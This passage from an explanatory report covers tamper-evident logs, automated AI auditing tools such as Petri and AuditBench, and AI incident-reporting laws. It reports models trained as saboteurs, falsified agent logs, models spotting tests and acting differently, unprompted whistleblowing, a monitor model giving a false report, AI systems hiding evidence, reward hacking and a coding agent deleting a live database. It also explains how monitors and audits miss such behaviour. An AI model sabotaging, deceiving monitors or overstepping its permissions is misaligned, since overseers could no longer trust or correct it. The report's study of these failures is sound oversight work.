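A witness is a person or organisation outside the keeper's control that holds a recent fingerprint. If the robot company had sent its insurer the fingerprint 29 on the evening of the accident, neither the rewritten chain, which ends in 65, nor the shortened one, which ends in 98, would match it. The insurer wouldn't need to see any of the records. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes such a scheme, in which each smart device sends a trusted outsider only one hash per log.

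Certificate Transparency does this publicly for the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Its logs are Merkle trees, and their operators sign each new root. Anyone can ask for proof that an older tree forms the beginning of a newer one, and outsiders can compare signed roots to detect an operator showing different trees to different people. Shaw (2026) notes in *No Decision Without a Record* that this leaves a gap, because an operator first promises to include a certificate by a deadline, and auditors can discover only later that the operator broke the promise.

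The witness has to be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator also runs the protected log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The table below draws on Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison of several arrangements.

| Where the fingerprint goes | Whom outsiders must trust | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage in the company | The company | Internal audits |
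| Timestamping authority | The authority | Parties that agreed on it beforehand |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Parties that agreed on it beforehand |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running | Disputes with no agreed witness |

Recording the roots for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum's main blockchain or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The cheaper option is affordable, but a robot company and its insurer can usually agree on an ordinary timestamping service and avoid the added complexity of a blockchain.

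If only the company holds the timestamps, it can hide the deletion of recent records. It could delete the afternoon's records, discard the evening timestamp and present the one from noon, which would still be valid. The witness should therefore keep its own copies, or the auditor should know that a timestamp is due every hour.

Witnesses also can't protect records made since the last fingerprint they received. With batches of 100 and one event a second, up to 100 seconds of records are unprotected at any time. A robot should therefore send a fingerprint immediately after a collision instead of waiting for the batch to fill.

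### Losing records in a crash

A crash can do the same damage as a truncation attack. Computers usually hold new data in memory briefly before writing it to permanent storage, and a power cut during that time erases it. The lost records are the newest ones, so the surviving chain is shorter but still valid.

Beshane's prototype for logging policy decisions gives each caller a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached permanent storage. Callers who keep their receipts can later demand the matching records, which makes truncation of the log harder to hide. If a write fails, the program stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering.

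These are the results for four parallel workers, the program's threads for handling requests:

| What happens before the answer | Requests a second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 1,717,597 | 0.001 ms |
| Policy check, record buffered in memory | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| Policy check, record in permanent storage | about 242 | 16 ms |

Most of the 16-millisecond delay is time spent queueing. The prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order, and each write takes about 4 milliseconds, so a request from one of four busy workers waits for roughly four writes. With eight workers, the delay doubled to 32 milliseconds and throughput stayed the same.

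Every design has to trade response time against the risk of losing records. If a program responds before the record is safely stored, a crash in between can leave an action with no record, but waiting for the storage delays the caller. Engineers can increase throughput by letting many requests share one write. If 50 requests shared each 4-millisecond write, throughput might reach about 12,000 requests a second, but every request would still have to wait for its write to finish. Copying the record to a second computer instead replaces the wait for the disk with a wait for the network.

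Shaw tested a similar system that decides whether software agents may use their tools. In five runs, Shaw crashed its database under a setting that reports records as saved before they reach the disk. The database lost the records of seven decisions that callers had received, at least one in every run, but all five chains still passed their checks. The database's documentation warns against this setting when someone will act on the assumption that the record is safe.

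With the safer setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs, 65 of which included a fault such as a crash, a full disk or a broken connection. This is encouraging, although Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it, and ran everything on one laptop.

The safer setting produced the opposite error. The log contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 requests got an answer only after more than two seconds, by which time the system's own client software would have given up. An auditor might find that the system allowed a refund the agent never made. The auditor needs the payment service's records to learn whether the money moved.

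Companies should store the record before taking any action that can wait and is hard to undo, such as paying a supplier or deleting a database. If the system can't write the record, it should refuse the action, which is called failing closed. By default, the client software in Shaw's system lets the action go ahead and notes the gap when it gets no answer, so a company that wants it to fail closed has to switch that setting on.

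A robot should brake immediately and record the command as soon as it can afterward, because a full disk must never prevent the robot from stopping. The recorder can also hold routine speed readings in memory briefly, provided that a small battery gives it time to save them if a collision cuts the power.

None of this helps if the storage burns or breaks. A witness holds only fingerprints of the records, so the company also needs a full copy somewhere else.

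### Sealing a record now and showing it later

A witness can also hold the fingerprint of a record that its owner wants to keep secret. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using this method to enforce a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots.

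Inspectors would find it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode, and no state would let them search it freely. Gubrud and Altmann therefore suggested checking afterwards that a person had ordered a particular attack:

1. The control console saves the data from just before and during the order. This includes what the operator saw, video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
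2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of that record and the time of the order.
3. The state keeps the record. Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit periodically and collect only the hashes and times.
4. If somebody later claims that the weapon acted by itself, the state produces the record, and the inspectors check that its hash matches.

A second glass box on the weapon would detect each shot or launch and receive the hash from the console. If the weapon fired before the order or without receiving one, the inspectors would have reason to be suspicious. Anyone who stole the treaty organisation's files would get only meaningless strings of characters.

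Gubrud and Altmann call this a conceptual sketch and admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the order. A state could also refuse to produce the record or say it was lost. The hash would show that a record had existed, and the refusal might count against the state, but the inspectors still wouldn't know who ordered the attack.

They also want states to be able to reveal only selected details. A single hash doesn't allow this, because inspectors need the entire record to recompute it. A state could instead split the record into parts and build a Merkle tree over them. It could then prove when the operator gave the command without showing the video.

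The same method would work for the delivery robot. The company could give its insurer the hash of the collision clip that evening and show the clip only if the pedestrian sued. For a short entry, such as a house number, the company should add a long random number to the entry before hashing it, so that the insurer can't guess the entry from the hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer another way to show only part of a log. Their recorder encrypts every event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. However, the recorder derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so a court that orders the company to hand over that key can read everything in the batch.

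### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Deleting a record from the middle of a chain breaks it, but data protection law may require the company to erase the personal data in that record. The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The company stores a clip of a pedestrian, for example, in an ordinary file, and the chain holds only a fingerprint computed from the clip and a random number. To erase the data, the company deletes the clip and the random number. The chain still passes every check because nothing in it has changed.

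The company can also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key later. This is useful when old backups contain copies that are hard to find, provided that no backup contains the key.

The keys must be generated independently, though. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying one event's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. The company would have to re-encrypt any other data it still needs from the batch under a new key, then destroy the batch key. Companies that expect many deletion requests would do better to generate a random key for each person.

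Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies EU data protection law. The time and street might still identify the pedestrian after the clip is gone, so the company may have to keep those details outside the chain too.

An auditor who arrives after a clip has been deleted can confirm that it existed but can't find out what it showed. The company should therefore add a new entry to the audit trail recording who deleted the clip, when and under which rule, so that auditors can tell a lawful deletion from the destruction of evidence.

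### What cryptography cannot establish

A false log entry can still have a valid signature. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by altering a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The harness's own hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

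Logs can also be wrong without sabotage. When the model behind SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, tried to call several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

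A second log, kept outside the harness, revealed the missing calls. It recorded the harness's messages to and from the model and the programs the harness started. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 deliberate falsehoods. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in 84 untouched logs. The second log works only if the harness can't write to it or bypass it.

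No chain or signature can show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account.

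Zhao and colleagues also prove this point in general. If an agent's owner writes all the records, an unlogged violation leaves the same records as no violation would, so no test of those records can tell the two cases apart. To support a claim that a person approved every email, an auditor needs a complete record kept by someone else, such as the gateway's. A single email without an approval disproves the claim, provided that the log of approvals is complete.

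Cryptography also can't show that the model named in the log is the one that ran. A company could name an expensive, well-tested model in every entry while running a cheaper one. The signature would prove only that the key holder signed the statement, as Beshane says of the prototype's receipts.

Trusted hardware can help an auditor verify which model produced an answer. Some processors support remote attestation, in which the processor runs a program in a protected area that the computer's owner can't alter, computes a fingerprint of the program, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The auditor compares the signed fingerprint with that of the published program. If the two match, and the program also hashes the model file before loading it and signs each answer, the auditor has good evidence of which model produced each one.

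Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation for the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls, though they haven't built this. Auditors could then check that the gateway was running the published code, rather than take the company's word that it had left the recorder switched on. They would still have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody had extracted the key. The agent must also have no way around the gateway, or it could act without leaving a record.

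Attestation verifies the recorder's program but not the accuracy of the sensor data it receives. If the delivery robot's wheel sensor is broken and reads zero, an attested recorder will sign and chain a speed of zero while the robot is rolling towards the pedestrian. Investigators would need a separate source, such as the robot's camera or a shop's security video, to discover the error.

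## Auditing by machine

Automated audit tools do one of three jobs. Rule checkers compare a company's settings and approvals with the controls it is supposed to follow. Log readers are AI models that search large sets of logs for signs of trouble. AI auditors test a model by inventing a situation, talking to the model and scoring what it does.

At the delivery-robot company, a rule checker could confirm in seconds that somebody approved the complaints agent before it went live. A log reader might find in a month's conversations that the agent had promised refunds it never made. The company would need an AI auditor to find out how the agent would treat a customer who lies about a manager's approval, if no customer has tried this yet.

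### Rule checkers

A rule checker connects to the systems where a company keeps its settings and records, such as its cloud provider, code repository and approval tool. Every hour or day, it copies the current values, compares them with the required ones and stores the results. One rule might require every robot's recorder to be on, and another might forbid deleting files from the log storage. Firms sell compliance reports based on such checks.

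The rule that Ojewale and colleagues suggest for high-risk systems, that no deployment may go ahead without an earlier approval covering it, takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def unapproved(deployments, approvals):
    return [
        d.id for d in deployments
        if not any(
            a.version == d.version
            and a.time < d.time <= a.expires
            and d.area in a.areas
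            for a in approvals
        )
    ]
```

For each deployment, the function looks for an earlier approval of the same version that covered the area and had not expired at the time. It returns every deployment without one. Suppose the safety manager approved version 4.2 on 6 May, for Northside only, until 30 June.

| Deployment | Version | Area | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 4.2 | Northside | 7 May | Passes |
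| D2 | 4.2 | Station | 8 May | Fails: wrong area |
| D3 | 4.3 | Northside | 9 May | Fails: nobody approved 4.3 |
| D4 | 4.2 | Northside | 5 May | Fails: approval came a day late |

A query that only compares deployments with the waivers for the same model, like the one for the P31 perception model, misses D3 because there is no waiver to compare it with. This function starts from the deployments and requires an approval for each.

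The checker still has gaps. It compares the expiry date only with the day the deployment began, so it would not report a violation if the robots in D1 were still running version 4.2 on 1 July. If the release script stops writing to the log, the list of deployments is empty and the function reports no violations, as it would after a month without any. The company can catch this by querying each robot for its current version and comparing the results with the log. The company should also run the checker on invented records like D2, D3 and D4 after every change to the code, to make sure it still rejects them.

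### Log readers and the base-rate problem

Older log-scanning software looks for fixed patterns, such as a login at an unusual hour. A language model can also judge whether an agent misled a customer, which is hard to express as a pattern. The company describes what counts as a problem, and the audit software gives the model one trace (the record of a single task) at a time. The model returns a score and a short reason, and people read the traces that score above a threshold.

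Because serious problems are rare, most flags can be false alarms even when the reader is accurate. Suppose a company has a million traces, of which 100 are bad, and a reader that catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 95 traces and wrongly flags 9,999 (1% of the 999,900 harmless ones). Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

People can't check that many flags for long. At ten minutes each, 10,094 traces would take about 1,680 hours, most of a year's work for one person. The usual remedy is to pass only the flagged traces to a second, more careful reader. The last row below assumes that this reader keeps the flag on 90% of the bad traces it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

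| | Bad traces | Harmless traces | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traces | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first reader | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| After the second reader | 86 | 200 | 30% |

People now have 286 traces to read, which takes about 48 hours, and three in ten of them are bad. But the company misses 14 of the 100 bad traces instead of 5.

The 2% is probably optimistic. The first reader has already wrongly flagged every harmless trace that reaches the second, and a similar model may make the same mistake for the same reason. If the second reader kept half of the false alarms, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct, and the second stage would help very little.

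The same reader's flags are right much more often when bad traces are common. If investigators already suspect one agent and 100 of its 1,000 traces are bad, the reader flags 95 of the bad traces and 9 of the harmless ones, so 91% of its flags are right. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of "95% detection" without knowing the rate of false alarms and roughly how many bad traces to expect.

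The 95% is also hard to verify. The reader missed five bad traces among the nearly 990,000 it didn't flag, and a person who read a random 1,000 of those would almost certainly find none of the five. Instead, the company has to plant bad traces and count how many the reader catches. If it catches 190 out of 200, the true rate is probably between 91% and 97%, provided the planted traces resemble the real ones.

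### Petri and its successors

Tools that read logs can only find what has already happened. In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source AI auditor that creates situations for a model to respond to.

A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. For the complaints agent, it might be "See whether the agent exceeds its refund limit when a customer says a manager agreed." An auditor model then plans the test and simulates the environment of the target, the model being tested. It can write the target's standing instructions, send messages as the customer, and make up tools and their results, so a search might return an order that never existed. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another.

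A judge model then scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers read the transcripts with the worst scores. People building such a test by hand have to write the fake emails, documents and tools, but using Petri takes them only minutes.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct a model's developers wouldn't want, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic was evaluating its own model, but it called the results very provisional and said the comparison was complicated because Sonnet 4.5's outputs often raised the possibility that it was being tested.

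The individual transcripts were more informative than the ranking. In some, a model working as an agent in a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it without being asked. To find out why, the researchers changed one part of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act alone, and when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. But some models also tried to report companies for pouring clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects these models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm, a possibility that a single whistleblowing score could not have revealed.

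Scores also depend on how well the auditor searches. Anthropic has since cautioned that failure rates may differ between models partly because the researchers didn't find the version of a scenario most likely to make each model fail. A low failure rate is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than a transcript of a failure is of bad behavior.

The second version of Petri, in January 2026, raised the number of seed instructions to 181. The third, in May, let users change the auditor and the target separately and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies will regard the results as neutral. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version is a joint project with testers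 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers test AI auditors by training a flaw into a model and checking whether the auditor finds it, much as airports test their baggage screeners by sending through bags with fake weapons.

Early results were poor. In the 2025 paper *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent that could chat with the target, analyse data and inspect the target's internal workings succeeded in only 13% of its attempts.

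The largest test so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each variant had one of 14 bad habits, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers also trained the variants not to confess. An investigator agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each variant and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged any guess correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each variant with each set of tools.

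| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model writing varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompting the target to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A helper model choosing the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the target's internal values to make it more honest | 22.3% |

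More evidence didn't always help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes barely used a tool, mistook noise for a signal, or had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. The Petri summaries lowered the overall success rate, but they helped the agent recognise models that defer too much to users, which it did in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. It recognised a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without. A company could therefore gain by running both kinds of audit and comparing the findings.

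How a flaw was planted mattered as much as the tools. Audits with the best tool succeeded 87% of the time on one group of variants that had learned their habit from documents describing it. The advantage over plain chat mostly disappeared for variants that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. Flaws in real products are not planted, so these figures poorly predict how often an audit would find one. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might also do better.

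Every model in AuditBench has a habit to find, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The scoring also ignores wrong guesses. An agent that names the right habit and nine the model doesn't have gets full marks, but a company that received the same list would have to investigate all ten.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two innocent versions that had no such training. Petri tested all five as it would before a real release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

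Bowman got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. Petri's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, Petri had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its report and averages obscured them. Averaging can easily hide a few high scores. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 1.0 for sabotage and the rest score 0.2, the average is only 0.204. Bowman found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

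The result supports keeping a person in the process and suggests that audit reports should list the worst transcripts next to the averages. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still have a one-in-four chance of clearing both. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler saboteurs, and ones that recognise when they are being tested, still need to be tried.

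### Models that recognise a test

If a model detects that it is being tested, it may behave better than in ordinary use, and the audit will then understate the risk. Petri's auditor can reveal the test through an implausible customer, contradictory tool results, or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to remove such clues, except those a test needs, such as giving an agent unusual authority to see whether the agent abuses it. It rewrites the seed instructions with more background detail and adds a realism classifier, a model that reads each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten.

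Among Claude models, the new instructions alone cut the rate at which targets mentioned being tested by a median of 21.7%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned being tested in 40% of transcripts would still do so in about 21% with both in use.

The count also includes only models that stated their suspicion. The researchers expected silent recognition to fall too but had no firm evidence that it did. Models often omit from their reasoning things that influenced their answers, so an auditor can't treat silence as proof that a model was fooled.

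Greater realism unexpectedly made the temptations easier for models to miss. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the temptations now came later, among more routine material, and that some models had not noticed them. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but this may not mean that their behavior had improved.

Another approach is to give the auditor material from real deployments. When Anthropic supplied real standing instructions, tool definitions and code, the share of audits that passed for real use in comparisons with real transcripts rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The researchers were auditing for reward hacking, which means passing a task's test without properly doing the task. The added realism made no significant difference to how often it occurred. That is mildly reassuring about earlier results for this behaviour, although the improved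 audits were still fairly easy to tell from real use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took the same approach when it built an addition to Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Petri's third version also has an add-on, Dish, which can run the target with its real instructions and inside the software that normally surrounds it.

### Checking the auditors

An auditor built on the same model as its target may share its blind spots. If both learned to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, the auditor will not flag the target for taking it.

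Treutlein and colleagues measured how much their models sabotaged by using one of the two innocent models as a judge. They had also made all three saboteurs from this model. When they asked the judge to find any flaw that might indicate sabotage, it found some even in the innocent models' work, but it never flagged an innocent model when they asked only for clear signs. However, an audit of the same model with Petri found a transcript in which it was acting as a monitor and gave a plainly false and misleading report. A company that used this model to read logs would need someone to check its reports.

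Petri 2.0 uses auditors and judges from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target on all 181 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged all 362 resulting transcripts for each target. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of bad transcripts. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. If they all learned the same misconception, they could miss the same 10%, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it was. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the share that all three miss is probably somewhere between these figures.

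People can also test monitoring by attacking it directly. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, and reported in March 2026 that this had uncovered several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar result from work at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both companies let outsiders look for weaknesses and publish that they had found some. A company learns more from this than from testing its log reader on its own examples. METR also argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents as carefully as their most important security systems, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

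These checks depend on auditors knowing what a safe result looks like. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors don't know this for the risk of humanity losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a company's tests, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to pass them. Cotra thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. The objection is weaker for a narrow question, such as whether an agent respects its refund limit, because people can agree on what counts as a failure.

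### What auditors lack

Professional AI auditors have more basic complaints. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, researchers interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 390 tools. They finished collecting the tools in September 2023, two years before Petri. Nearly half of the tools helped auditors set or manage standards, and many of those were just statements of principle. About 120 measured how well a system performed. Only two helped auditors communicate their results, both by displaying datasets.

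One study found no tools for cleaning and organising audit data, although auditors said this took up much of their time. For one government auditor, 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant. A shared log format would save much of that effort. Auditors also doubted some of the analysis tools they had. Of the tools for explaining a model's behaviour, 42% were proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the methods.

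Above all, practitioners lacked access to data. One wished for "something to force people to give me their data" and said that companies usually admit only auditors who will praise the technology. Companies that do offer access often require auditors to explain their plans first, which gives the companies a chance to prepare. Collecting data without permission carries legal risks, and in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising. One journalist still preferred to work from outside, because a company controls what invited auditors see and because a system's effects on people are visible in its outputs.

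The study covers mostly North American and European organisations, and its interviewees came partly from the researchers' professional networks. Many interviewees studied online platforms, where outsiders can at least observe what users see, which they can't do with an agent that works only inside an AI company.

METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of the most advanced AI. Assessors of that risk could learn a lot from a developer's internal transcripts, which record what its AI agents did in the company's own work. Because these transcripts show real work, they largely avoid the problem that artificial tests can give a false impression of how agents behave in practice.

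Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it marks.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like that of its own employees and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is hard to meet in full because METR needs the companies' permission to see anything and uses their models for free.

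Assessors who read internal transcripts also face the base-rate problem. If 100 transcripts in a million are bad, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. Assessors need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad transcript, and they also need a reader that recognises it. The calculation holds only if the sample is random, so the assessors have to draw it themselves from the complete set instead of accepting a selection from the company.

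## Reporting incidents to authorities

Companies can usually choose which auditors see their records, but incident-reporting laws require them to report serious accidents. They must tell an authority about certain failures within days or weeks, often before anyone has examined the logs. The authority then decides whether to ask for more information.

### Five sets of duties

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Publication | Penalty |
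|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Crash soon after automation was on, with certain harm or damage | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes | Federal road-safety regulator | Standard form and narrative | Monthly, with redactions | Up to $27,874 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harm | Authority where it happened | Incident, then findings and remedy | No general duty | Set by national law |
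| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | Date, plain description, why it qualifies | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the financial services department | Much as in California | Yearly reports by the office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
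| UN Regulation 185 | Serious safety events, and performance in normal use | Short-term and periodic reports | Authority that approved the car | Events, safety problems and remedies | Left to national law | National law; loss of approval |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are the latest it may do so, and it can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later investigation of the cause, so an engineer who patches a faulty model before then could break the law.

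Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. In practice, providers will probably have nothing to report before then.

The two state laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. California's law has been in force since January 2026. The critical safety incidents it covers include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either injures or kills someone. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's law, amended in 2026 to resemble California's, takes effect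 on 1 January 2027.

Once Regulation 185 takes effect, manufacturers of driverless cars will have to monitor the cars in use and report to the authority that approved them. The authority can then compare the cars' performance with the safety case.

Many software agent failures fall outside all five. For example, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, but nobody was hurt, no car was involved, and coding agents aren't normally high-risk systems under the AI Act. The public knows about the incident because the founder wrote about it.

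### How the US order works

The US order is the most useful of the five to study because companies have been filing reports under it since 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued the current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in 2025. The order binds only the companies it names. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), its request for permission to keep collecting the reports.

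The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended, or if someone tried to switch it on during that period, even if it did not turn on. Without this window, a company could avoid reporting a crash because the system had returned control to the driver two seconds earlier.

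The company must report a crash within five calendar days if anyone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any of the vehicles needed towing. The injured person or the inflated airbag can be in the other vehicle.

Less serious crashes must be reported only if they involve automated driving systems. The company must report such a crash by the fifteenth of the following month if it can reasonably expect property damage to exceed $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. This rule excludes many cases in which someone else hit a stationary robotaxi.

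The term "crash" includes incidents in which a car made no contact itself but contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision, for instance by braking abruptly in front of it.

The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of a crash, whether from a sensor, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper. They apply even if the company hasn't verified the facts or doesn't believe them. NHTSA chose this trigger to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh, so many first reports are incomplete. If the company later learns something materially different about a crash with a five-day reporting deadline, it must update certain fields in the report by the fifteenth of the next month.

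The order differs on this point from Article 73, which lets a provider look for a causal link before reporting. A regulator that accepts allegations gets more reports of crashes that the system didn't cause, but the company has less opportunity to convince itself that it needn't report.

### Three invented crashes

Three hypothetical crashes illustrate the order's rules. Each happens on a public road in the United States, and the order names the companies involved.

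On 28 May, a van rolls into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light. Nobody is hurt, both vehicles drive away, and the taxi company expects the damage to cost $700. The same day, another driverless taxi scrapes a bollard while turning and does $300 of damage. On 3 June, a driver using Level 2 assistance takes over by steering and hits a cyclist 12 seconds later. The cyclist is only bruised. The carmaker first hears of the crash on 20 June, when the cyclist writes to complain.

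| Step | Taxi at the light | Taxi and bollard | Driver and cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a crash? | Yes: impact and damage | Yes: impact and damage | Yes: impact and injury |
| Was the system on in the last 30 seconds? | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 12 seconds before |
| Was there a five-day trigger? | No | No | Yes: a cyclist was struck |
| Was there reportable property damage? | No: under $1,000, and the van struck the taxi | Yes: one vehicle, which struck an object | Not needed |
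| Result | No report | Report by 15 June | Report by 25 June |

Small changes in the facts change the reporting requirement. If a damaged sensor raises the first taxi's repair bill to $1,400, the company must file a monthly report. If the Level 2 driver hits a parked car instead of a cyclist and does $8,000 of damage, with no injury and no airbag deployment, the carmaker doesn't have to file a report, because property damage alone never triggers one for Level 2.

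The second case could also become more serious if the taxi company learned on 2 July that an ambulance had taken its passenger from the scene to hospital with a neck injury. The crash would then meet a five-day trigger, so the company should report it again by 7 July.

If the second taxi had missed the bollard by a centimetre, there would have been no crash and therefore no report. The order probably doesn't apply to the delivery robot that broke a pedestrian's wrist either, because it covers only vehicles made primarily for public roads and the robot uses the pavement.

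### What the companies and critics wanted changed

NHTSA received fourteen comments on its plan to keep the order for another three years, four of them from one person. Most were supportive, but nearly all included requests for changes, and the agency made none.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, wanted Level 2 systems removed from the reporting order. It argued that the driver remains responsible and that NHTSA already gets data on defects from other programmes. By its figures, Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025, so an order written for a new technology will soon cover most new cars on sale. The group said a duty that large should go through normal rulemaking. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations.

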